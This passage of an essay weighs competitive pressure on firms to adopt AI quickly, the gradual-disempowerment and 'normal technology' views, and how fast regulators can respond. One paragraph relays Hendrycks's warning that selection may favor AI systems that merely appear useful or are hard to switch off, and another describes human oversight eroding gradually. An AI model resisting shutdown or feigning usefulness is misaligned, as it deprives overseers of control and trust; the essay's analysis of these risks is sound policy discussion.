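Firms can rush even if waiting is fairly safe, because they act on what they believe about competition. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses the classic example of a bank run, in which a bank fails because enough customers wrongly believe it is failing and withdraw their money. In the same way, if investors and lenders decide that firms without AI have no future, those firms will find it harder to raise money, and some that could have survived will close.

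Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar process with skills. If firms expect AI to take over a task, they stop training people to do it. After a few years they have too few skilled workers and need the AI more than they otherwise would.

Managers also have personal reasons to hurry. Suppose a rushed AI project costs a firm $1 million more on average than a careful one. The manager may still prefer to rush, because if the project fails, they can say that every competitor made the same mistake. A manager who waited while competitors succeeded has no such excuse. Once a few well-known companies move quickly, other managers are safer copying them than deciding for themselves.

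Surveys suggest that many executives feel this pressure. In IBM's 2025 survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64% said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood their value. In a survey for the software company Dataiku the same year, 74% of chief executives said they could lose their jobs within two years if they didn't deliver measurable gains from AI. Both companies sell AI products and benefit from a sense of urgency. The results don't show whether executives cut back on safety. Only 37% of those in IBM's survey thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" about technology.

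### The case that AI will differ

The most important objection to using this history is that AI can displace people without any firm closing. Suppose a firm hands over 10% of its remaining human decisions to AI each year. People would make about 35% of its decisions after ten years and 12% after twenty. The firm stays open, so closure statistics don't capture this change. Kulveit and colleagues describe a version of this in which people stay prosperous as the economy grows but lose their influence over it.

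Hendrycks's argument also doesn't depend on firms closing, because it concerns selection among AI systems. This selection requires only that systems differ, new ones resemble old ones, and some spread more than others. It could work much faster than selection among firms, because a company can replace its AI system in a day and copy whichever one its competitors are using. Buyers would favor useful systems, but Hendrycks warns that they would also favor systems that only appear useful or are hard to switch off.

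New firms run largely by AI could also speed up selection among firms. Few companies can hire and train people fast enough to take most of their rivals' customers within a few years, but a company whose workers are mostly software might be able to expand just by renting more computers. Low fixed costs would help such companies start, and rapid improvement in AI would leave older firms less time to copy them.

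Past technologies automated particular tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still has to decide what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do both and eventually compete with people at nearly all mental work. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. Electrification also started gradually, and factories' output per hour began rising quickly only in the 1920s.

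Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the main obstacles lie outside the technology, so even AI that improves itself can't remove them by improving its own design. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies couldn't safely put thousands of unproven cars on the road to learn faster. Much of an organization's knowledge is also unwritten, so an AI system can't simply read it.

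This reply is convincing for an AI-run hospital or insurer, which would need licenses, money and the public's trust, but weaker for a company that sells software over the internet. Low fixed costs help AI-run newcomers to start, but they also let an established firm buy much the same AI.

Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that makes the process worse but leave out the feedback that would slow it, such as strikes, political movements and customers who refuse to deal with machines. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies that profit from AI to use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and workers to lose bargaining power as employers need them less. It is an open question which effect will be stronger. Jedlička's criticism rests on theory and historical analogy, not on measurements of resistance to AI.

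### How much time regulators have

Congress took 28 years to regulate steamboats effectively. After an explosion killed 13 people in New York harbor in 1824, the House considered a bill to investigate the danger, but it failed. A bill to require inspections failed in 1832. Congress passed a weak law in 1838, after another explosion killed 151 people, and an effective one in 1852.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will take decades to transform the economy, regulators can learn from accidents in one industry at a time and write rules for each, as Congress did, only faster. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor oppose emergency powers and favor making society better able to withstand AI's harms. But they see a danger that firms will adopt AI too quickly for regulators to step in, so they want governments to track how fast it spreads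 in high-stakes work.

If Hendrycks and Kulveit et al. are right, waiting for accidents before regulating AI could be fatal. Oversight might disappear gradually, without a disaster large enough to make legislators act, and by then companies and governments might depend too heavily on AI to reverse course. Regulators would need to set rules on human control before firms reorganized around AI. The shortest timetable comes from *AI 2027*, which, according to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), expects AI agents to surpass people at virtually every task within two years. On that schedule, a law passed at the usual pace could come too late.

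People who believe AI is exceptional don't always favor slowing it down. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Western countries must not slow their defensive capabilities while adversaries speed up offensive ones. *Radical Optionality* argues that waiting has its own risks, although uncertainty about AI tempts governments to wait.

Requiring firms to test AI before using it in important decisions would probably drive few of them out of business, even if foreign competitors faced no such rule, because firms that fall moderately behind rarely close as a result. A year's delay could do far more damage to a company that builds AI, because its customers could switch to a better model from abroad. Rules for these companies therefore depend more on agreement between countries, which takes time to negotiate.
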